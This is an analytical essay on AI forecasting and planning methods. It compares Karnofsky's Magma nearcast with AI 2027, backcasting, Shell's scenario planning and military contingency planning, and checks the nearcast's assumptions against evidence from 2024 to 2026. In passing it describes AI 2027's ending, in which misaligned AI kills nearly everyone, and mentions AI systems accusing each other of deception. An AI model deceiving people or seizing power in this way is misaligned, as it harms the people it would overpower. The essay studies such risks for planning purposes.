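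About 70% of this gain comes from worlds that differ from the nearcast. If the preparation did 1 point of harm in those worlds, the total would be 0.4 − 0.92, a loss of about half a point, even though the advice was excellent for Magma. A planner whose scenario is unlikely should therefore spend at least as much time checking the advice's effects outside the scenario as improving it for the scenario itself.

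### How often five assumptions hold together

Karnofsky made five main assumptions about Magma. If each independently has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The complete scenario would then be unlikely even though each assumption is more likely true than false.

Karnofsky's assumptions aren't independent, though. If transformative AI arrives soon, developers are more likely to have trained it in a familiar way and the rest of the world has had less time to change. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 50% chance of a near world, in which each assumption has a 90% chance of holding, and a 50% chance of a later world, in which each has a 30% chance. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall. But the chance that all five hold is now:

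0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

This is almost four times the earlier figure. It could be as high as 60%, but only if the assumptions were always either all true or all false. Dependence between the assumptions can also lower the figure. If transformative AI comes soon because many companies are racing towards it, Magma is less likely to have a lead of 6 to 24 months.

Much of the advice may also still apply when an assumption fails. If a plan works as long as at least four of the five independent assumptions hold, it applies about 34% of the time, and if it needs at least three, about 68%. It also matters which assumption fails, because some advice, such as strong security, depends on very few of them. So although the whole scenario would come true only about 8% of the time, preparing for it would be useful more often than that.

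### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely than it is

Planners have to judge these probabilities themselves, and imagining an event can distort that judgment. John Carroll tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. He found a similar effect when people imagined a successful season for a college football team.

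Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter later found, in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested thought that event more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, some householders heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second.

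The effect can reverse. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness. Students who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. This suggests that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can picture it. Karnofsky chose a fast takeoff partly because it is easier to picture, so his readers, and perhaps Karnofsky himself, may overestimate its chances compared with slower and messier transitions.

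Adding detail to a scenario can also make it more convincing while making it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts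 the *conjunction fallacy*.

The wording of a question makes a large difference. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of men. Of those asked for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. Of those asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. A nearcaster could use this method by asking, "Of 100 worlds in which transformative AI arrives by 2030, in how many does one company have a lead of six months or more?" It would also help to write down the probability of the assumptions before writing the story, and to describe a slow takeoff in as much detail as a fast one.

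Most of these experiments used brief exercises, and people who spend a year on a forecast may react differently. The only available comparison from AI forecasting is ambiguous. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was writing a detailed scenario set in 2027. Over roughly the same period, his co-author Lifland's median moved from 2035 to 2031. Lifland attributes most of that change to a new model and better test results, though he thinks an earlier change came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

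### What AI 2027 claimed to be

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how readers treat this kind of work. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down a little and aligns its systems.

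OpenBrain resembles Magma, but Kokotajlo and colleagues were explicitly making a prediction. They called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They denied that it was a recommendation, whereas Karnofsky was looking for recommendations. They also admitted that much of their work was guesswork and that it showed only one of many possible futures.

In Daniel Filan's interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They tried to choose the most likely answers to the biggest questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI in the story develops.

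He also pointed out that choosing the most likely event every month produces an unrealistic story. If there is a 3% chance of an extraordinary event each month, the best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, even though critics can correctly call each of them unlikely.

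The hopeful ending is closer to a nearcast. Lifland said the team wanted to assume success and work out what it would look like. They tried to write a version in which aligning the AI took longer than a few months, but couldn't find a realistic way for the world to get that much time. This result is useful whatever year AGI arrives. The team also hoped a second ending would keep readers from thinking they were certain of the first.

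### How readers took it

Many readers focused on the year. Lifland told Filan that this was partly because of the title, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was the team's *mode*, the single most likely year, rather than its median. The median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, can be later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the median is the end of 2028, and there is a 65% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

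This confusion made later revisions look larger than they were. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new medians, or had presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed a Guardian report under a headline saying that the end would come later and that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. The broadcaster did mention in the article that 2027 had been only the "most likely" date.

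Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI forecasts, had called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he treated the revision as proof that the forecast had failed, and reported that a senior White House adviser felt misled. His original objection, that the future would almost certainly not unfold as described, is true of any scenario that detailed, including one in which AI progress stalls. Marcus also claimed that AGI was not coming during President Trump's term. A median of about 2030 doesn't support such certainty, and Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

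Other critics examined the model behind the dates, and Lifland credited two of them, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with finding real faults in it. The team made changes in response. Such faults directly weaken a prediction but would do less harm to a nearcast, because its date only needs to be likely enough to prepare for.

### How the forecasts moved

The table shows each forecaster's median for AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project also calls this *top-expert-dominating AI*.

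| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Part of the reason was a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland made a similar change.

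Because the scenario made so many specific predictions, the team could also compare it with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures. They also recorded misses, such as the prediction that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026. Karnofsky's nearcast can't be scored this way, since most of it concerns what Magma should do.

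In the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also acknowledged that they had been unclear about whether they were forecasting when AI would actually arrive or when it would arrive if nobody slowed it down. Their published material implied they were forecasting the actual date, but some of them had been assuming no slowdown. They decided to assume in future forecasts that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible.

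This makes the forecasts partly conditional, like a nearcast, so an overall probability also has to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of AGI by a certain date is 50% if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30% chance of a major slowdown that would cut that figure to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. The condition also makes a failed forecast easier to excuse, because almost any delay could count as a slowdown. Forecasters can avoid this by saying beforehand which events would count.

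### Where forecasters disagree now

The forecast dates moved sharply again in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI Futures forecasters, who all now thought that a *superhuman AI researcher*, able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

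Mowshowitz thinks such a system is somewhat less likely than not in 2027, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as their baseline. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that standard tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using data from inside OpenAI, he finds that the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than one would expect from AI 2027 or METR's trend.

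People can disagree about when AGI will arrive even when they expect the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AI that can do what people do.

Such judgments can change a forecast by about a year. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed of 20 times normal. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so automation would arrive around May 2028. If AI actually made coding only 1.2 times as fast, which is the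 top of a range that METR reported in a study but thought too low, automation would arrive about a year later. If AI did make coding twice as fast but the gain doubled every 3.5 months, it would arrive around November 2027.

### Questions to ask of a scenario

Forecast arrival dates can move by years within months, so readers need to know how much a document depends on them. The best way to tell is to ask whether a later arrival would change its advice. If every recommendation depends on one year, the document is a prediction, even when it is worded as a conditional. Mowshowitz applies this test in both directions, rejecting plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

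It also helps to ask what evidence would show that the authors were wrong. Slower progress than AI 2027 describes would count against that scenario. Slow progress would damage the Magma nearcast less than finding that a precaution fails even when all the assumptions hold. Authors who accept neither kind of evidence against their work haven't claimed much.

Readers should check whether a nearcast says how likely its assumptions are, separately from how likely success is. Karnofsky gave a probability for early transformative AI, but not for all five Magma assumptions together. If a document gives a date, it also matters whether the date is a mode or a median, and whether it assumes that nobody slows down. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs to know how soon transformative AI could arrive without one, while a student choosing a degree needs the probability that it will arrive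 before graduation, allowing for possible slowdowns.

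## How nearcasting compares with backcasting, scenario planning and military contingency planning

Long before Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, energy researchers, oil companies and armed forces were planning for futures they couldn't predict. Like him, they had to draw useful advice from imagined conditions that might never arise. But their methods had different starting points and produced different kinds of plan.

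Applying each method to the same question makes the differences easier to see. Suppose Magma's leaders want to be ready to hold back a finished model for six months if its safety tests go badly. A nearcaster takes the assumptions about Magma as given and writes a timetable. Staff might spend the first month re-examining old tests, the next three retraining the model and the last two letting trusted rivals inspect it. The nearcaster then asks what Magma needs to have ready beforehand, such as contracts that let those rivals in, which Magma could start on immediately. But the timetable assumes a lead of at least six months, so it is little help if a competitor is ready in three.

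### Backcasting

Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the present. John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He drew on studies of "soft" energy paths, which relied on efficiency and renewable sources instead of more large power stations. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, trace those studies to the aftermath of the 1970s oil shocks. In these studies, experts described an energy system they wanted, and analysts worked out how feasible it was.

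In backcasting, the planner sets a goal and describes the world in which people have reached it. The planner then works out what must have happened shortly before, and what before that, until they reach something people can do now. If the steps would take more time than is available, the planner has to change the goal, the date or the route.

Backcasting differs from extending current trends, which can make an unwelcome future look inevitable. Mander and colleagues (2008) argue that a problem like climate change calls for more radical thinking because it requires society to move away from long-term trends. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, far beyond the period a nearcast covers.

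To backcast Magma's delay, a planner starts from the day its leaders decide to wait, when both leading rivals have promised to wait too and inspectors can check that they do. The planner then works backwards. The inspectors needed three months to arrange access to the data centres. Before that, the companies negotiated for six months, and before that, their lawyers spent five months making sure that competition law allowed an agreement. These invented figures add up to 14 months. If transformative AI is a year away, Magma has to overlap some steps or settle for a weaker agreement.

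Karnofsky's wish list for Magma is already a little like backcasting, because he reasons back from what Magma would need to what people should start now. But a nearcaster begins with a dangerous situation that nobody chose, rather than with success. Backcasting is the better method when people agree on a goal, current trends lead away from it and there is time to change course. It suits AI less well where people disagree about the goal, for example about whether anyone should build superintelligence. It also doesn't help Magma decide what to do if it can no longer reach the future it wanted.

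### Scenario planning

Scenario planners write several contrasting stories about the future and look for decisions that make sense in more than one of them. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the American futurist Herman Kahn often gets the credit for the method, but Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. The American version came to emphasise how probable each future was, while the French version came to emphasise what should happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell avoided both approaches and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

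*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) explains how Shell came to scenario planning. In 1965, the company introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and suited a world of "more of the same". Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, which would make the system's forecasts badly wrong.

Shell's planners began by combining obvious uncertainties. A trial in France used two: how much natural gas would be available, and whether the government would open up the oil market. Wack found that the four resulting scenarios led only to simplistic and conflicting strategies. The planners later showed top managers four scenarios for the whole company, but the managers couldn't base any action on those either.

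The planners made more progress when they separated uncertainties from *predetermined* events, meaning those that had already happened but whose effects had yet to appear. In Wack's example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect high water within days. The planners also studied the interests of each major actor. They expected Iran's oil reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, so they concluded that Iran would come to prefer raising prices to raising production.

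A scenario planner at Magma could treat the chips that rivals have already ordered as predetermined, but how those rivals would respond to a six-month delay depends on their interests. A company that must show investors a new product by December will probably press on, while one with steady income from other businesses can wait. The planner might write a story about each kind of rival and look for precautions that help in both. Magma would also learn that it needs to know more about its rivals' finances.

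Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the team usually wrote two. A nearcaster who wants more variety could therefore start by adding one nearcast that differs from the first in an important way.

Scenario planning is most useful when an organisation's leaders share a picture of the future that they have never examined. It can take a lot of their time. Joseph Jaworski spent his first six months as head of Shell's scenario team interviewing more than 100 executives, for three or four hours each. Afterwards, the leaders may understand their situation much better but still not have decided who will do what.

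### Military contingency planning

General staffs have kept plans for possible wars since the nineteenth century. Townsend (2017), in *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning*, describes that year's edition of the American manual as the fifth version of joint planning doctrine since 1995. NATO published a new edition of its equivalent manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), in June 2026.

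A military planning staff works out what its mission requires and states its assumptions. It then develops several courses of action and tests them against what an opponent might do. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into a detailed plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* requires commands to offer several feasible options and to tell decision-makers what the risks are.

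Military planners use assumptions to fill gaps in what they know, and treat them as true until they have facts. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, an article in Small Wars Journal, reports that doctrine requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". It recommends keeping the list short and asking what would happen if each assumption turned out to be false. Planners can use the answers to choose which *branches* to prepare, meaning alternative plans for when events take a different course. Each branch needs a *trigger*, an observable event after which the commander should consider switching to it.

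Some of Karnofsky's assumptions would fail this test. He chose a fast takeoff partly because it is easier to picture, which doesn't make it essential or realistic. The assumption about human feedback is essential for planning how to train judges, but Magma can plan most of a six-month delay without it. The length of the lead is essential, so Magma most needs branches for different lead lengths. In Karnofsky's defence, military planners usually know which country and forces they are planning for, while Karnofsky had to choose an actor and a situation before he could plan anything.

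A military planner would first write the main plan for the six-month delay and then add branches. If a competitor announced a release date within the six months, Magma might shorten its tests and ask the government to intervene. If somebody stole Magma's model, Magma might end the delay early and concentrate on defending computer networks. The plan would name the person who decides whether a trigger has occurred and set a time limit, perhaps 48 hours, for the decision.

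The 2017 manual treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of *campaign plans*, which direct a command's everyday work. A *sequel* covers what to do after a particular outcome. Magma could do the same by making the delay a branch of its ordinary release plan, because a delay plan in a separate document is easy to approve but hard to carry out. With the delay in the release plan, staff would know which product launches to cancel and whose computing power the safety team would take over.

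Military contingency planning works well for an organisation that already has people, equipment and authority, and that may have to act quickly in a situation it can roughly foresee. It works less well when nobody has noticed the assumptions that matter. Marshall, writing in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, therefore wants staffs to manage their implicit as well as explicit assumptions, and to prepare alternative plans that hedge against the risk of those assumptions being wrong.

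### Assumption-based planning

Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit that advises the US military, developed a procedure for finding those unnoticed assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that the procedure grew out of a US Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends to find a most likely future. This was reasonable during the Cold War, when the main opponent was clear, but much less so after the Soviet Union collapsed.

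The procedure starts with an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break within the period of the plan.
3. Choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
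4. Choose *shaping actions*, which try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway.

In the later book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls the important assumptions *load-bearing* and illustrates the steps with a dinner date. If the plan depends on an unreliable car, taking it to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

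The unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. For the Army exercise, the researchers asked 16 experts at RAND to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to say what the Army's job now was. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, which showed that the Army's plans depended on this role. A nearcaster could ask people from AI companies to imagine that they had been asleep for three years and that Magma was now a month from transformative AI. They could ask ten questions before advising Magma. Whatever they ask about is probably an unwritten assumption of the plan.

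This method most directly addresses the weakness of a plan built on a single scenario. Much of the advice to Magma depends on no competitor releasing a comparable system for at least six months. A competitor could release one sooner if it found a better training method, if a cautious rival lost patience or if a thief stole Magma's weights. Signposts might include an unusually large training run at a rival or the dismissal of its most cautious executives. Magma could make an early release less likely by improving its security and negotiating an agreement to wait. As a hedge, it could prepare a ten-week version of its six-month safety programme and decide now which tests to drop.

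To serve as a signpost, an observation that would void one of Magma's assumptions has to appear early enough to act on, and it should be hard to misread or fake. If the first sign is that a rival is ready to deploy, Magma has already lost its lead. Dewar and colleagues point out that the United Nations stepping into one conflict doesn't prove that it has replaced the United States as peacekeeper. One impressive test score from a rival is similarly weak evidence, particularly if the rival published the score itself.

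Dewar and colleagues decide when to start a hedge by counting back from the earliest date at which the assumption could plausibly fail. If a rival could catch up in ten months, and the ten-week programme takes four months to prepare, Magma has to start preparing within six months, even if no signpost has appeared by then.

Linking each action to one assumption makes a plan easier to revise. Suppose Magma prepares for a single worst case in which a rival catches up, a thief steals its weights and the government turns hostile. If the government proves friendly, Magma will find it hard to tell which preparations it can drop. If it had prepared for each threat separately, it could drop the preparations for a hostile government and keep the rest.

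The procedure doesn't produce a complete plan, because it doesn't cover what to do if all the assumptions hold. It is also less useful for a plan that sets no limit on resources, because planners who didn't have to make trade-offs reveal less about their assumptions. The Magma nearcast sets no such limit, so before using the procedure, a nearcaster could restrict Magma to 100 safety researchers and a tenth of its computing power, and see which precautions it could still take.

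| Method | Starts from | What it gives Magma for a six-month delay | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearcasting | One near future much like the present | A timetable, and a list of things to prepare now | A definite actor may soon face a decision that nobody has thought through |
| Backcasting | A future that people want | A chain of steps, with an estimate of whether there is time for them | People agree on a goal and have time to change course |
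| Scenario planning | Uncertainties and the interests of the main actors | Two or more stories about how rivals respond | Leaders share a view of the future that they haven't examined |
| Military contingency planning | A mission and stated assumptions | A main plan with branches, triggers and a named decision-maker | An organisation may have to act quickly with the resources it has |
| Assumption-based planning | An existing plan | Signposts, shaping actions and hedges for each weak assumption | A plan exists, but the future it assumes is very uncertain |

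### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Shell's response to the oil crisis of 1973 is the standard success story for scenario planning. That October, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped supplying several countries that supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

Shell's planners had anticipated much of this. The studies Wack describes found that crude oil producers would soon have almost no spare capacity, and that Gulf producers would have reason to limit output. In the scenarios of 1971 and 1972, the planners considered a shift of power from oil consumers to producers. They issued six more scenarios in January 1973. In one, the world responded too late to a coming energy shortage, prices spiralled and producer governments nationalised the industry.

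The introduction to Wack's article credits the scenarios with preparing Shell's managers for the crisis, though not for its timing. The management magazine strategy+business goes much further, crediting scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the price shocks of 1973 and 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986, the fall of the Soviet Union and the rise of Muslim radicalism.

It is harder to show that the scenarios improved Shell's results. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats the claim that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the large oil companies, but notes that scholars dispute whether scenario planning caused the rise. A company's rank also depends on what happens to its competitors. When producer governments took over oil fields, the companies that owned the most oil in those countries had the most to lose, however well they had planned.

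The planners also wrote eight scenarios in one year, so it isn't very surprising that one resembled what happened. The last two, about a likely energy shortage, came nine months after the first six, at about the time the embargo began. The planners deserve more credit for their reasoning about why producers would want to sell less oil, because it explained the change and didn't depend on a lucky choice of scenario.

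Much of the evidence also comes from people connected to Shell. Wack headed the business environment division of its planning department, and Wilkinson and Kupers both worked for the company. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving member of the scenario team, but people who remember a prediction 40 years later may remember the successful ones best. Their account isn't entirely flattering, since they report that top managers largely ignored the team's scenarios of economic growth and shifting power in the 1980s, and that the scenario operation was nearly shut down at least three times. This makes it harder to believe that scenarios guided Shell through every crisis of the period.

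Shell's first scenarios were well made by ordinary standards but changed nothing, and it took a long time to get managers to listen. That delay may be the more useful lesson for a nearcaster, because a nearcast can fail in the same way if it answers a question that no executive was asking.

### Evidence that planning methods improve decisions

To find out whether a planning method works, someone has to compare decisions made with it and without it. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that following one plan over time can't prove the value of the method behind it unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They proposed asking whether planners found the method useful, and concluded on that basis that their own was a success. But planners may like a method that makes them feel well prepared even if it doesn't prepare them.

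One of Dewar's later examples is from late 2000, when he and his colleagues noticed that a manufacturing company's plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar claims only that the company was "not entirely surprised", and he admits that it is difficult to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented.

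Wilkinson and Kupers cite two surveys that provide broader evidence. In a survey of 77 large companies, René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz found that formal efforts to look ahead helped companies notice change, respond to it, learn and influence others. However, a company that has spent years on such efforts has reason to report that they were worthwhile. In the other survey, by the consulting firm Bain, 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011, but this shows only that the method was popular.

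Experiments allow a proper comparison, though usually on small problems. In 2013, the management researchers Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment in which scenario planning improved students' decisions and made them less sensitive to how a problem was worded. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through several possible futures for Canada, they gave so many of those futures a substantial chance that the probabilities added up to well over 100%.

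These results are compatible. Imagining several futures may help people notice options and dangers but make them worse at judging how likely each future is. Shell's planners avoided that problem by refusing to give probabilities, but a funder who has to choose between preparing for an early and a late arrival needs them. It would be sensible to use scenarios to find out what might go wrong, and then estimate the probabilities separately, checking that those of mutually exclusive futures don't add up to more than 100%.

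An AI company could run a small version of the comparison that Dewar and colleagues had in mind. It could give two teams the same plan for a six-month delay and ask only one to look for weak assumptions and prepare hedges. Both teams would then do a one-day exercise in which a rival unexpectedly announced a release. If judges who didn't know which team was which saw no difference between the teams over several exercises, the company would have reason to doubt the method, or at least the way its staff used it.

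### What nearcasting gains and what it lacks

A nearcaster works on only one future and so has time to go into detail. Karnofsky could ask what Magma should do when two of its AI systems accuse each other of deception, a level of detail that would be hard to get to in a study of several possible worlds. Planning for a specific company also makes it easier to notice unanswered questions, such as who would tell Magma's investors about a delay.

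Nearcasting is also faster, because one person can write a first version without interviewing 100 executives. Speed matters if transformative AI may be only a year or two away, since a rough nearcast that Magma has before it makes a decision could be more useful than an excellent set of scenarios that arrives afterward.

The most serious gap in the Magma nearcast is the lack of a second scenario to show which advice depends on the first. Karnofsky considered how events might turn out differently, such as careless developers pulling ahead, but only within the same basic scenario. A second nearcast in which Magma has a shorter lead would be an easy place to start.

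The nearcast also has few triggers. Karnofsky describes circumstances that might justify drastic measures, but not the observations that should make Magma switch from one course to another. He had reason to leave this open, since nobody in 2022 could predict the situation in enough detail to write good rules. But Magma could still set triggers that require a discussion rather than a particular response. For example, it could agree that its leaders will meet within two days of a confirmed theft to decide what to do.

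Nobody has a duty to keep the nearcast up to date. Karnofsky hoped people would repeat the exercise every few years, whereas a military command has staff whose job is to revise its plans. A company that adopts a nearcast could give this job to whoever would have to carry out the six-month delay. That person would need to know which assumptions to watch and have enough authority to make the company's leaders reconsider the plan when an assumption fails.

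## How the 2022 assumptions held up from 2024 to 2026

By December 2026, the Magma nearcast needed many revisions. Some of its assumptions still described the leading AI companies fairly well, but the one about lead time did not, and much of the plan depends on it. The table gives Karnofsky's wording for each technical and competitive assumption, with a verdict on how well it held up and what that means for his advice.

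| Assumption | Wording in 2022 | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer in front | "a particular AI project or company" | Several companies trade first place, and indexes disagree about who has it | Fails | Agreements with rivals come first |
| Lead | "6-24 months" | Three to 15 weeks between American companies, and about seven months over Chinese ones | Fails for one company, and barely holds for the American companies together | Have a safety programme ready that takes weeks |
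| Ability to delay | "Some (but not unlimited) deliberate delay is possible" | Companies paused for between 11 days and six weeks or more | Holds, but for weeks | Do slow work before the pause |
| Training | "Human feedback on diverse tasks" | Developers rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark | Half holds | Attack the tests as well as training the judges |
| Opaque models | "We still can't say much about what's going on inside" | Researchers have partial tools, and models write out their reasoning | Mostly holds | Don't train models against the tools used to check them |
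| Nearness | "knowably near, but not yet here" | Systems do much more research work, but experts disagree about what remains | Nearer, but not knowably so | Prepare without waiting for agreement |
| Few other changes | "fairly minimal" | The wider economy has changed little, and AI research has changed a lot | Holds outside the AI companies | Plan for AI that already helps to build AI |

### How quickly rivals catch up

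Karnofsky's assumption about lead time looked reasonable soon after he wrote the nearcast. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

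The seven-week figure understates companies' leads because it tracks models rather than companies. When OpenAI replaces its own best model with a better one, the figure treats the old model's lead as over, even though OpenAI is still ahead. The time a different company took to pass each leading score is a more useful measure, and it can be calculated from Epoch AI's figures for several recent leaders.

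| Leading model | Score | Rival that passed it | Score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4 | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 153.8 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 155.6 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 158.3 | 12 weeks |

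The longest of these gaps is just over half of Karnofsky's six-month minimum. Nobody could say with confidence which company was Magma, either, because the scores are too uncertain to rank the best models reliably and different indexes disagreed. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than 11 points wide. Three months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index.

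American companies as a group have a longer lead over Chinese ones. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, six months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that score.

But Magma also has to consider *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in an earlier analysis. So even if every company with a closed model agreed to hold back, the world might have a comparable open one within about four months. It could take longer if the closed system stays inside the company, because some open-weight developers learn from released closed models.

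On this evidence, the American companies together have a lead near the bottom of Karnofsky's range, and no single company's lead falls within that range. In the nearcast, Magma can start its safety work while it looks for deals to extend its lead. But a company only eight weeks ahead needs the deals before it can do most of that work, and it eventually needs Chinese and open-weight developers to take part.

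### Whether benchmarks measure Magma's lead

Karnofsky estimated how far behind rivals would be on transformative systems, whereas public rankings measure the time between releases of much weaker ones. A company could realistically have a far better model that it hasn't released. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

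Unreleased models don't necessarily make the real lead longer, though. If Magma has a secret model six months ahead of its public one, its rival may have one too. The leaders of both companies would then have to guess at the gap, and each would have a reason to assume its rival is further along than it appears. Two models with equal benchmark scores may also differ a great deal in how much they speed up research, which matters most.

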